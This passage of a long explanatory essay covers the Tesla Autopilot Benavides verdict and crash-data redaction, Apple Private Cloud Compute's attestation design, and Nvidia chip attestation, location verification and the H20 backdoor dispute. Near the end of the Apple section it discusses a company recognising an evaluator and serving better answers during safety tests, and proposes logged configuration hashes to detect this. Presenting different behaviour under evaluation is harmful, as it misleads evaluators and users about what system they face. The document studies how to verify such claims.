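to stop. From 107 metres away, the car would have had nearly two seconds to spare before it needed to brake. When Autopilot shut off, only about 46 metres remained, and even instant braking could not have prevented the collision, though it would have made it much slower. This doesn't prove that the car should have braked. Radar also picks up harmless stationary objects such as signs and bridges, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated.

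Some of the data helped Tesla by confirming that McGee had overridden the speed limit, and he admitted that he wasn't looking at the road. But Tesla had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned the car. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue on Autopilot. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of it. As the trial opened, Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on small roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla replied that it tells drivers in its manuals that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to take over.

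In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set compensatory damages at about \$129 million, of which Tesla's share was about \$43 million, and added \$200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla had refused to settle for \$60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs told The Spokesman-Review that they had turned down a confidential settlement offer, partly because they wanted the public to know about the dispute over the data. Tesla had won two jury trials over Autopilot in California in 2023, but many similar suits had been dismissed or settled before trial, so the public had seen little evidence of this kind.

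Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In a statement quoted by Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla argues that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the net compensatory award. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the cap would reduce the total to about \$170 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment.

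The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November, when Curley reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

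The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can get crash data without suing. Its 2021 standing general order requires carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance or automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. In 2024, President Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in 2025.

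In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted a record 236 reported Tesla crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Raw counts are a poor measure of danger, however. Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies, and Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted by Engadget, notes that it also collects more crash data in real time. A carmaker whose cars don't transmit crash data may never learn that its driver-assistance system was on during a crash. Tesla's integration therefore makes its crash record look worse than its rivals' and gives NHTSA reports it might otherwise never get.

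The public gets much less. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* says that Tesla has redacted the crash description in 99.9 percent of its 3,763 reports as confidential business information. Artvoice gives no source for its count, but individual cases fit the pattern. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, writes that after a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a school board member, the company reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described the same difficulty with further deaths. Readers of the public file can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD, or which version.

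NHTSA receives the unredacted reports, but the redactions prevent researchers, journalists and bereaved families from checking the agency's work. Tesla may have sound commercial reasons for hiding some technical details, though Artvoice reports that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their descriptions.

NHTSA has several inquiries into Tesla's driving systems. The vehicle counts overlap, so they should not be added together.

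| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million at first, later 3.2 million | Engineering analysis, one step before a possible forced recall |
| FSD running red lights or driving on the wrong side | October 2025 | About 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation, with Tesla's answers due in February 2026 |
| How Tesla certified the Cybercab | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Audit query |
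| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | NHTSA is deciding whether to grant a petition for an investigation |

The investigation of traffic violations began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints and had sent Tesla a formal request for information. It later gave the company five more weeks to answer, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. NHTSA is also examining how Tesla reports crashes, after some reports arrived months late.

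American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can check the certification afterwards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) asks what process and data Tesla used to certify the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and how far it relied on deciding that some safety standards did not apply. The school-zone petition, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), relies on three links to videos. Outsiders can film a speeding car, but they need Tesla's logs to find out why it was speeding.

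### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says its systems make driving much safer. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Tesla also counts a crash if Autopilot shut off in the five seconds before impact, so a late shutdown like the one in McGee's car does not remove a crash from the total.

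The main criticism is that drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer anyway. Suppose cars crash 0.3 times per million miles on motorways and 1.5 times elsewhere, and that a system has no effect on safety at all. If drivers use it for journeys that are 95 percent motorway, the rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 1.5 = 0.36$$

crashes per million miles. Ordinary driving that is 30 percent motorway gives $0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.14$. The useless system appears three times as safe. (The rates are invented.) Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and found that most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

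Teslas are also newer than the average car, and the national figures may define a crash differently. When drivers take over in time to prevent a crash the system would have caused, the system gets the credit in the statistics. At the Benavides trial, an expert witness said Tesla's safety report had "no math and no science" behind it, according to *Tesla Lied About Autopilot*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to the company. That is too harsh, because the miles and crashes are presumably real. But Tesla doesn't publish mileage data that outsiders can audit, so nobody else can properly adjust for these differences. Tesla also claimed a 25-fold improvement in safety-critical situations for FSD version 15 but gave no baseline, according to UA.News.

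Tesla's opponents make weak comparisons too. The Dawn Project (2026), a campaign group, says Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash at about four times the rate of the average human driver. The two rates are hard to compare because robotaxis drive mostly on city streets and companies report minor knocks that human drivers never mention to the police. The group's founder also owns a company that sells software to carmakers.

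NHTSA's own tests are better evidence, though they cover less. The 2026 Model Y was the first car to pass the agency's new driver-assistance tests, according to FenderBender's *2026 Tesla Y is First Vehicle to Pass new NHTSA ADAS Benchmark*. The tests cover functions such as braking for pedestrians and staying in a lane, but not how FSD handles a whole journey.

### No quarrel between suppliers and no second set of records

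Integration made Benavides simpler in one way, because no supplier blamed another's compiler or chip, although McGee's car may still have had an Nvidia processor, which Tesla used until early 2019. Tesla and McGee, the driver, blamed each other, and McGee had only his memory as evidence. Tesla's logs may show that a driver was at fault. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) discusses a later fatal crash in which, according to reported vehicle data cited by a commenter, the driver pressed the accelerator fully and reached 73 mph on a residential street. If accurate, this data matters a great deal to Tesla's defence. Such evidence would be more convincing if someone other than Tesla could confirm it.

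The car itself is the closest thing to an independent source. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving safety, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a small memory card behind the dashboard can hold data going back to the day of purchase. The data is in a proprietary format and "super painful" to extract. Federal rules require carmakers to make tools available for reading event data recorders, which save basic facts such as speed and braking just before a crash, but not for reading the record of what the driving model detected. Courts can order disclosure, and new European rules also provide for this, but an order is of little use if the company sincerely believes it has nothing to disclose.

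Cars could help with that problem through a small technical change, sending NHTSA a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the file) whenever they upload a snapshot. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would prove that the file existed and let an expert check later that nobody had altered it. The plaintiffs in Benavides would have known from the start that there was a recording to ask for. But a hash can't show whether the car recorded everything that mattered, because Tesla also decides what goes into the snapshot.

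## Apple Private Cloud Compute: an integrated system built so that outsiders can check it

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple announced it in June 2024 with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Until 2026, PCC ran only on servers with Apple's own chips and operating system, so Apple controlled about as many layers as Tesla does in its cars. But Apple puts hashes of the software these servers run in a public log, and later publishes the software itself. This makes PCC the best example of an integrated system that isn't opaque.

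Apple needed an unusual design because it can't protect prompts the way it protects iMessage conversations, which only the sender and recipient can read. A language model needs the prompt in readable form. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but the security firm Trail of Bits points out in its analysis *PCC* (2024) that it doesn't yet scale to large language models.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs. "Enforceable guarantees" rest on technical limits instead of staff policies. "No privileged runtime access" means that Apple's engineers can't bypass the protections even in an emergency, so the servers have no remote login. "Non-targetability" means that an attacker can't target one person's data without attacking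 the whole system. "Verifiable transparency" lets researchers inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it. All five requirements concern privacy and security, not the quality of the answers.

### One request, step by step

When a task such as summarising a long email thread is too large for an iPhone, the phone has to show that it may use Private Cloud Compute without revealing whose phone it is. It does this with a single-use credential based on a blind signature.

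In outline, the phone picks a random number $m$ and disguises it by multiplying it by $r^e$, where $r$ is another random number and $e$ is part of the signer's public key. The signer raises the result to a secret power $d$. All the arithmetic is modulo $N$, a large number that is also part of the public key, and the keys are chosen so that $r^{ed} \equiv r$. The result is

$$(m\,r^e)^d \equiv m^d\,r^{ed} \equiv m^d\,r \pmod N.$$

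The phone divides by $r$ and keeps $m^d$, a valid signature on $m$. Anyone can check it later by raising it to the power $e$, which gives $m$ again. But the signer never saw $m$ while signing, so it can't link the credential to a particular phone. (Real implementations also hash and pad $m$.)

The phone then contacts Apple through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, receives the name of the model the phone needs and a few similar details. It sends back a list of servers that are likely to be free.

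Each server has a certificate for its chip and an attestation containing measurements, which are hashes of the software it is running. The phone verifies the certificate and checks that the measurements match a release in Apple's public log. Apple can add entries to this log, but it can't remove one without detection. In the simplest kind of append-only log, each new entry $x_n$ goes into a running hash,

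$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, x_n).$$

If Apple altered entry 20, every later hash would change, and anyone who had saved $h_{50}$ could detect the alteration. Apple's log has a more complex structure but serves the same purpose.

If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. Using a group of servers lets another take over if one is busy, and keeping the group small limits the damage from a break-in. With 2,000 servers and groups of 20 (both invented numbers), an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 percent of requests and couldn't choose whose.

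One server decrypts the request with a key that nobody can copy out of its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The server then runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the server's data storage, so any data left from before the restart is unreadable.

### What researchers receive

Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are already out. A bad release could handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. But its hash would already be in the log, so Apple couldn't publish a cleaned-up version in its place.

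The images contain compiled programs, which take considerable skill to read. They include the start-up software and the Secure Enclave's firmware, both unencrypted, a first for any Apple platform. Apple has also released the source code of some important parts, including the programs that create and check attestations, under a licence that limits its use.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a test environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac has been able to run, modify and debug the server software since October 2024. Only the start-up process and the core of the operating system differ from those on a real server. The environment comes with demonstration models, so it is much better for studying what happens to a user's data than the answers users get.

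Apple also pays for reports of faults. Its 2024 list offered up to \$1 million for an attack that let an outsider remotely run any code on a server, \$250,000 for access to request data outside the protected area, and \$50,000 for accidental disclosure caused by a configuration error. None of the listed categories covers a wrong or harmful answer.

### What the checks establish

| Claim | Evidence for outsiders | What they still take on trust |
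|---|---|---|
| The server runs software listed in the log | Signed measurements, which the phone checks | The key in the chip and the phone's own software |
| That software does not keep or leak data | Software images, some source code, the test environment | That researchers have found the serious faults |
| The server contains genuine Apple hardware | An outside audit of Apple's procedures | Physical security at outside data centres |
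| The chip does only what Apple describes | Very little | Apple's design and its manufacturers |
| The compiler translated the code correctly | Compiled programs, which experts can inspect | Most of the translation |
| The model's answers are safe | None from PCC | Apple's testing of its models |

Apple writes the program on the phone that checks the servers, and could in principle release an update that skipped the check. Sending such an update to everyone would be risky for Apple, because researchers can examine iPhone software too and Apple has published this program's source code. Users still depend on someone actually examining the software.

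PCC deals with compiler risks better than most systems. Its measurements cover compiled programs, and its servers block the creation of new code while they run, so a researcher who disassembles a program sees the instructions the server's processor will execute. But if a compiler fault silently made a program produce wrong numbers, as one in Google's TPU software did, the program's measurement would still be valid. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) calls the need for user trust a fundamental challenge of confidential computing, which means processing data inside hardware-protected areas.

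Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An observer from outside Apple monitors this second check. Ernst & Young's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the procedures for approving servers between May 2025 and April 2026. Before a server gets a certificate, it must pass five checks, and staff from three separate Apple teams must take part. The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective.

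That is good evidence about the approval of hardware, but the audit covers little else. Ernst & Young expressly gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and did not examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers. The firm wrote the report for Apple, its business customers and members of one of its research programmes. Other readers may not rely on it, according to a notice at the front, which is a strange limitation for evidence about a system meant to earn public trust.

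### The fault a researcher found

Trail of Bits called Apple's design "exceptional" in 2024 but also described flaws. Later, a researcher at the security company Sentry used Apple's own test environment to find a serious fault in the software that prepares a server when it starts up. The fault could undermine PCC's privacy guarantees. Apple paid \$150,000 for the report, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

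According to MITRE's public record of the fault, *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker in a privileged network position might have been able to leak sensitive information. Gaining such a position is much harder than sending a request over the internet. The record lists all PCC server software before release 5E290.3 as affected.

A server with the fault could still pass the phone's check, because the check only identifies the software. An outsider would have had little chance of finding the fault without the published software and the test environment. Apple provided both, and also gave this researcher a financial reason to look. Finding one fault doesn't show how many remain, and Apple can't expect researchers to read every release closely.

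### The move to Google's servers

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that some PCC requests would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's original servers remain in use. Apple had also used the technology behind Google's Gemini models to build its own new models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the five requirements are unchanged and that Apple keeps complete control of the PCC software. Apple devices will send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved.

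The promise matters more now that more companies supply parts that handle private data. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud describes as the hardware root of trust for its infrastructure, could be one of these roots.

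Two roots help with some risks but not others. Suppose each of four companies independently has a 1 percent chance of supplying a component with a serious hidden weakness. The chance that two particular companies both do so is

$$0.01^2 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01 percent, while the chance that at least one of the four does so is

$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 percent. If an attacker has to defeat both roots to forge an attestation, the smaller figure is the relevant one. For a leak from a component that handles readable prompts, the larger figure is closer, because one bad component may be enough. (The percentages are invented, and real weaknesses aren't fully independent.) The arrangement also makes Apple's guarantees depend partly on attestation by Nvidia's GPUs, which has its own roots of trust and its own disputes.

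MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the system was not fully implemented when Apple announced it, and that Apple planned to add the remaining protections gradually during the summer preview. Apple promised to publish all the software for the Google servers and to let researchers test live servers in a special mode. It scheduled the updated security guide and details of the research programme for later in 2026.

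Some requests were already going to Google's servers by July. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that the change had reached some apps in iOS 26, and that both iOS 26 and iOS 27 showed users a permission prompt. The prompt is useful because the two versions of PCC require trust in different companies. But the choice is demanding for someone who only wants an email summarised, because it depends on details of chips and attestation that few users will know.

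### Whether one owner is necessary

Owning the whole system made the first version of PCC easier to build. Apple could change the phone and the server together, leave out the usual administrative tools, and publish low-level software without a supplier's consent. It also wrote a new machine-learning stack for the servers. A company that rented servers and bought its chips elsewhere would have had to negotiate much of this with its suppliers. Apple did not move to other companies' hardware until two years later, after those companies had developed suitable protections, and it needed help from Google and Nvidia.

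Google owns at least as many layers as Apple but gave outsiders less to check when it launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. The service runs Gemini models on TPUs for requests from users' devices. Google hired the security company NCC Group to assess it, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on this, including 15 on the public report. They examined the overall architecture and parts of the code but not the AMD-based protection platform or the phone apps. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report several faults, including a timing weakness that might identify users under particular conditions but that they considered hard to exploit. The phone trusts a key held by Google, whose internal systems check the servers before letting them use it. The assessors conclude that users are well protected against a rogue employee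 but not against Google "as a whole organization". They consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware can always add a hidden way to extract data. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of the server programs but leaves outside inspection of the attestations to future releases.

The assessors' point about hardware also applies to Apple's own chips. But Apple's software design makes a betrayal by the whole company harder to hide, because phones won't send data to a modified server program unless it is in the public log. The two companies had similar control over their systems, so the difference comes mainly from what each chose to build and publish.

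Smaller companies can use the same method with other people's hardware. Tinfoil (2025), which runs AI in hardware-protected areas, checks that the measurement signed by the hardware matches one recorded in Sigstore, a public log for software. Google Cloud offers customers tools that let an app verify a server before sending it an encrypted prompt. Both examples show that the basic check doesn't require one company to own the whole stack, though neither shows that a small company could match all of PCC.

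### Whether the method could support safety claims

A common weakness in AI safety testing is that the public can't confirm that the model an evaluator tested is the model users get. PCC already has most of what is needed to fix this. Apple protects the model files against alteration the same way it protects the code. A service could also put hashes of the weights, the serving software, its settings and any safety filters in the public log. An outside evaluator would test that exact configuration and sign a statement of the results. The user's phone could then check that the server was running the configuration named in the statement.

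The evaluator wouldn't need a copy of the weights, since a hash doesn't reveal them. The tests could run on an attested server, whose signed measurements would show which configuration produced the answers. Anonymous requests would make it harder for the company to recognise the evaluator and supply better answers during the test, though the questions might still reveal who the evaluator is.

The filters belong in the hash because they can change the answer after the model has finished. This is feasible, as Google's design shows. Google runs the servers that check answers against its policies inside hardware-protected areas, and other servers verify those servers' software before exchanging data with them. Anything that enters the prompt from outside, such as hidden instructions from the company, would also need a hash or a statement that the tests didn't cover it.

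Such a scheme would make changes below the model visible. When Anthropic removed the workaround that had hidden the TPU compiler fault, the weights stayed the same but the sampling code changed. A log of the whole configuration would have shown a new entry that day, and the old test results would no longer have applied automatically. The entry wouldn't have revealed the fault, but an evaluator would have known from it when to repeat the tests. A company that updates its software every few days would find repeating them expensive, and would probably want to argue that minor changes don't need a full new evaluation. The scheme also wouldn't improve a weak evaluation, because a matching hash shows only that the configuration is the one that was tested.

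PCC's privacy rules also make safety failures harder to investigate. If a model gives someone dangerous medical advice, the server will have deleted the conversation by the time anyone investigates. Tesla had a recording that it failed to find, but Apple would have no record at all. Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's engineers in 2025, though the problem was milder. To solve this, the server could sign a receipt containing hashes of the prompt, the answer and the configuration, and the phone could store it with the conversation. The user could then prove which system gave the advice without Apple keeping a copy.

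## Nvidia data-centre chips: attestation, location tracking and the dispute over hidden functions

When an iPhone sends a request to an Nvidia GPU in one of Google's data centres, the phone relies partly on the GPU's signed statement about the software running on it. Other cloud customers can request the same kind of statement. Some American lawmakers also want to use the chips' signatures to locate exported chips. In 2025 the Chinese government asked Nvidia whether its chips already had a built-in way to be tracked and switched off. The answers about software, location and hidden functions all depend on keys and firmware from Nvidia.

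### How a GPU proves what it is running

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered attestation since the H100, released in 2022. During manufacture, each chip gets its own secret key, stored in a part of the circuit that outside software can't read. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with a copy of the secret key could imitate the chip, so anyone checking a chip must trust that Nvidia kept no copy and ran a secure production line.

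When the chip starts up, it takes a hash of each piece of firmware, called a measurement, before running it. Nvidia wrote the measurement code and decided what it covers. A function built into the circuits has no file to hash, so the measurements don't include it.

The checker then sends a challenge, a random number $n$ that nobody has used before. The chip puts $n$ and its measurements $m_1, \dots, m_k$ into a report and signs it with its secret key $K$, or with another key that $K$ vouches for:

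$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_K(n, m_1, \dots, m_k).$$

The new number stops a dishonest operator from replaying a report that the chip signed before someone changed the firmware. But Nvidia's firmware assembles the report, so the checker has to trust that firmware to report its own measurements correctly.

Next, the checker needs to know that the signature came from a real Nvidia chip. The chip's certificate is the first in a chain, each signed with the key of the next, ending in a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. Nvidia also keeps the list of certificates it has withdrawn. If Nvidia issued a certificate to a program pretending to be a GPU, the chain would still look valid.

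Finally, the checker compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version of its firmware and driver. A match shows that the chip is running what Nvidia released. But much of that software is closed, so outsiders can't read the code behind the hashes. Apple, by contrast, later publishes the software behind the hashes in its public log. Customers can make the comparison themselves with Nvidia's open-source tools or use Nvidia's online service, in which case they also rely on Nvidia for the result.

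For most cloud customers this is a reasonable arrangement. They worry about the cloud company's staff, other customers on the same machines and criminals who break in, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to help any of them. Attestation does much less for a customer who suspects Nvidia itself, or who suspects a government that could give Nvidia orders.

### Measuring distance by response time

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In the leading alternative, a trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

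A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the round trip takes $t$ seconds, the distance $d$ is at most

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2} = \frac{200{,}000 \times 0.020}{2} = 2{,}000 \text{ km}$$

for a reply that arrives after 20 milliseconds. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km. Slow routers, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign all make it seem farther away than it is, so an operator can't bring a chip closer by delaying its answer.

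Suppose a buyer in Malaysia has resold a chip to a company in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from a landmark server in Singapore. A signal over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, so a 20-millisecond reply would rule out Shenzhen. It wouldn't rule out all of China, because a circle of 2,000 km around Singapore just reaches the southern tip of Hainan. A cautious checker would also allow for radio or satellite links, which carry signals at almost 300,000 km a second. That widens the circle to 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen. In practice, a chip in Malaysia should reply in a few milliseconds, which would rule out China even over these faster links.

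Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expects location verification to be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre it is in within a city.

CSET's researchers compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, said that only physical inspections and response-time checks were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them.

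The method is cheap by the industry's standards. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that software alone could verify the location of existing chips. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers put the firmware update at less than \$1 million and expect the method to need 100 to 500 new landmark servers. At about \$25,000 a year each, the servers would cost \$2.5 million to \$12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary servers from Google's cloud, so the server estimate may be too high.

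IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that response times are no use while chips are unplugged in a crate or a warehouse. A chip that doesn't respond also hasn't necessarily been smuggled. If 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are offline on a given day for repairs or lack of work, and another 50 are silent because smugglers have them, only about one silent chip in 20 has been smuggled. IAPS suggests using response times as a first filter and sending people or video cameras when something looks wrong, which seems sensible.

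The method also assumes that nobody has extracted the key from any of the chips. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on protections of this kind, and a smuggler, unlike most cloud customers, has physical access to the chip.

### The accusation about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits on exports to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any code, test results or chip analysis with the accusation.

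Chinese officials may have had Bill Foster in mind when they raised concerns about hidden functions in Nvidia's H20. Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Given these remarks, Chinese officials could fairly ask what the H20 contained, but Foster was describing what engineers could do with existing parts and did not claim to have found a working off switch.

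Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. Its chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that such features "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). That is a good argument against building them, but it isn't evidence that the H20 has none. Nvidia released neither the chip's firmware source code nor an outside examination to support its denial.

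Reports emerged the following week that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of servers with AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. authorities allegedly placed secret tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, Nvidia replied that it did not install secret tracking devices in its products. If the reports are right, investigators added the trackers to particular shipments, so the trackers are not evidence of what is in the H20's circuits.

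The claim that the H20 can be tracked is more plausible than the claim that it can be shut down remotely. Any chip that can sign a challenge can take part in a response-time check without a hidden function, as long as its operator installs suitable software and lets the chip respond. Remote shutdown would require a mechanism that lets an outside message disable the chip, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20.

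Nvidia would have great difficulty proving that there is none. The H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, which has about 80 billion transistors. A tester can send commands to the chip and see whether anything odd happens, but a designer who wanted to hide a switch would make it respond only to a secret code. With a code of 128 bits, a tester who tried a trillion combinations a second would on average need

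$$\frac{2^{127}}{10^{12}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{26} \text{ seconds},$$

or about five billion billion years. Taking one chip apart would not clear the others in the shipment. Even a chip with no such function today could acquire one through a firmware update, which Nvidia signs. Attestation can't settle the matter either, because it would confirm that the chip is running Nvidia's own firmware, and that firmware is what the regulator distrusts.

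Clean tests can't disprove the accusation, however many are run, though a single working demonstration would prove it. Nvidia could reduce the doubt by publishing the firmware's source code and making its builds reproducible, but this wouldn't rule out a hidden function in the circuits. Buyers can protect themselves without settling the question by running the chips in a data centre with no outside connection. This would block an off switch triggered by a remote message, but not one triggered by a hidden timer, and the data centre would fail every location check.

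### The Chip Security Act

While Nvidia was telling China that its chips had no hidden functions, Congress was considering whether to require that chips be tracked openly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and eight members of the House introduced a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill covers high-performance AI chips under two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of chips being diverted or tampered with.

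The first version of the Chip Security Act gave industry 180 days to comply. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows up to a year (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It would require "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but only as far as is practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. The Commerce Department would choose the techniques. According to Infobae, the options include inspections, sworn statements from companies, and chips that signal their position when they connect.

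These options vary widely in strength. A smuggler who has set up a shell company will not hesitate to make a false statement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also argues that random inspections would work better than the "periodic" ones the text calls for, because a company that knows the date can move its chips beforehand. I think the objection is right, and Commerce could address it without a change in the law.

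The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, that of course they could implement tracking, though they never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

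Nvidia gave other congressional staff a different account in 2025, according to former staffers who spoke to Semafor. They said the company had called the requirement impossible without entirely new technology, and easy to fool even then. Semafor's report is cited here second-hand, through Freedom Bunker. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as having called location verification by software "technically feasible to develop".

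Some of these statements conflict less than they first appear to. Software can easily locate chips if the operator installs it and leaves it alone, but the Act is aimed at operators who want to hide their chips, which are much harder to locate. Nvidia's engineers could honestly have believed both points. This explanation fits Foster's account less well, because he was asking about the requirements of his own bill.

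Critics also doubt that knowing a chip's location is useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check couldn't distinguish between these uses, but it would catch some of the many chips that smugglers physically move into China. Tavenner cites one estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia calls the amount insignificant and points to recent court cases, but these include only smugglers who were caught.

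By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed little. The final text and the votes were still to come, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that this route inhibits debate, a fair criticism here because the bill leaves the choice of method to officials.

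### Fleet Intelligence and the conflict of interest

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It lets data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use, faults and software settings of their GPUs, and shows roughly where the chips are. Operators could choose whether to use it, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, and Nvidia repeated that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

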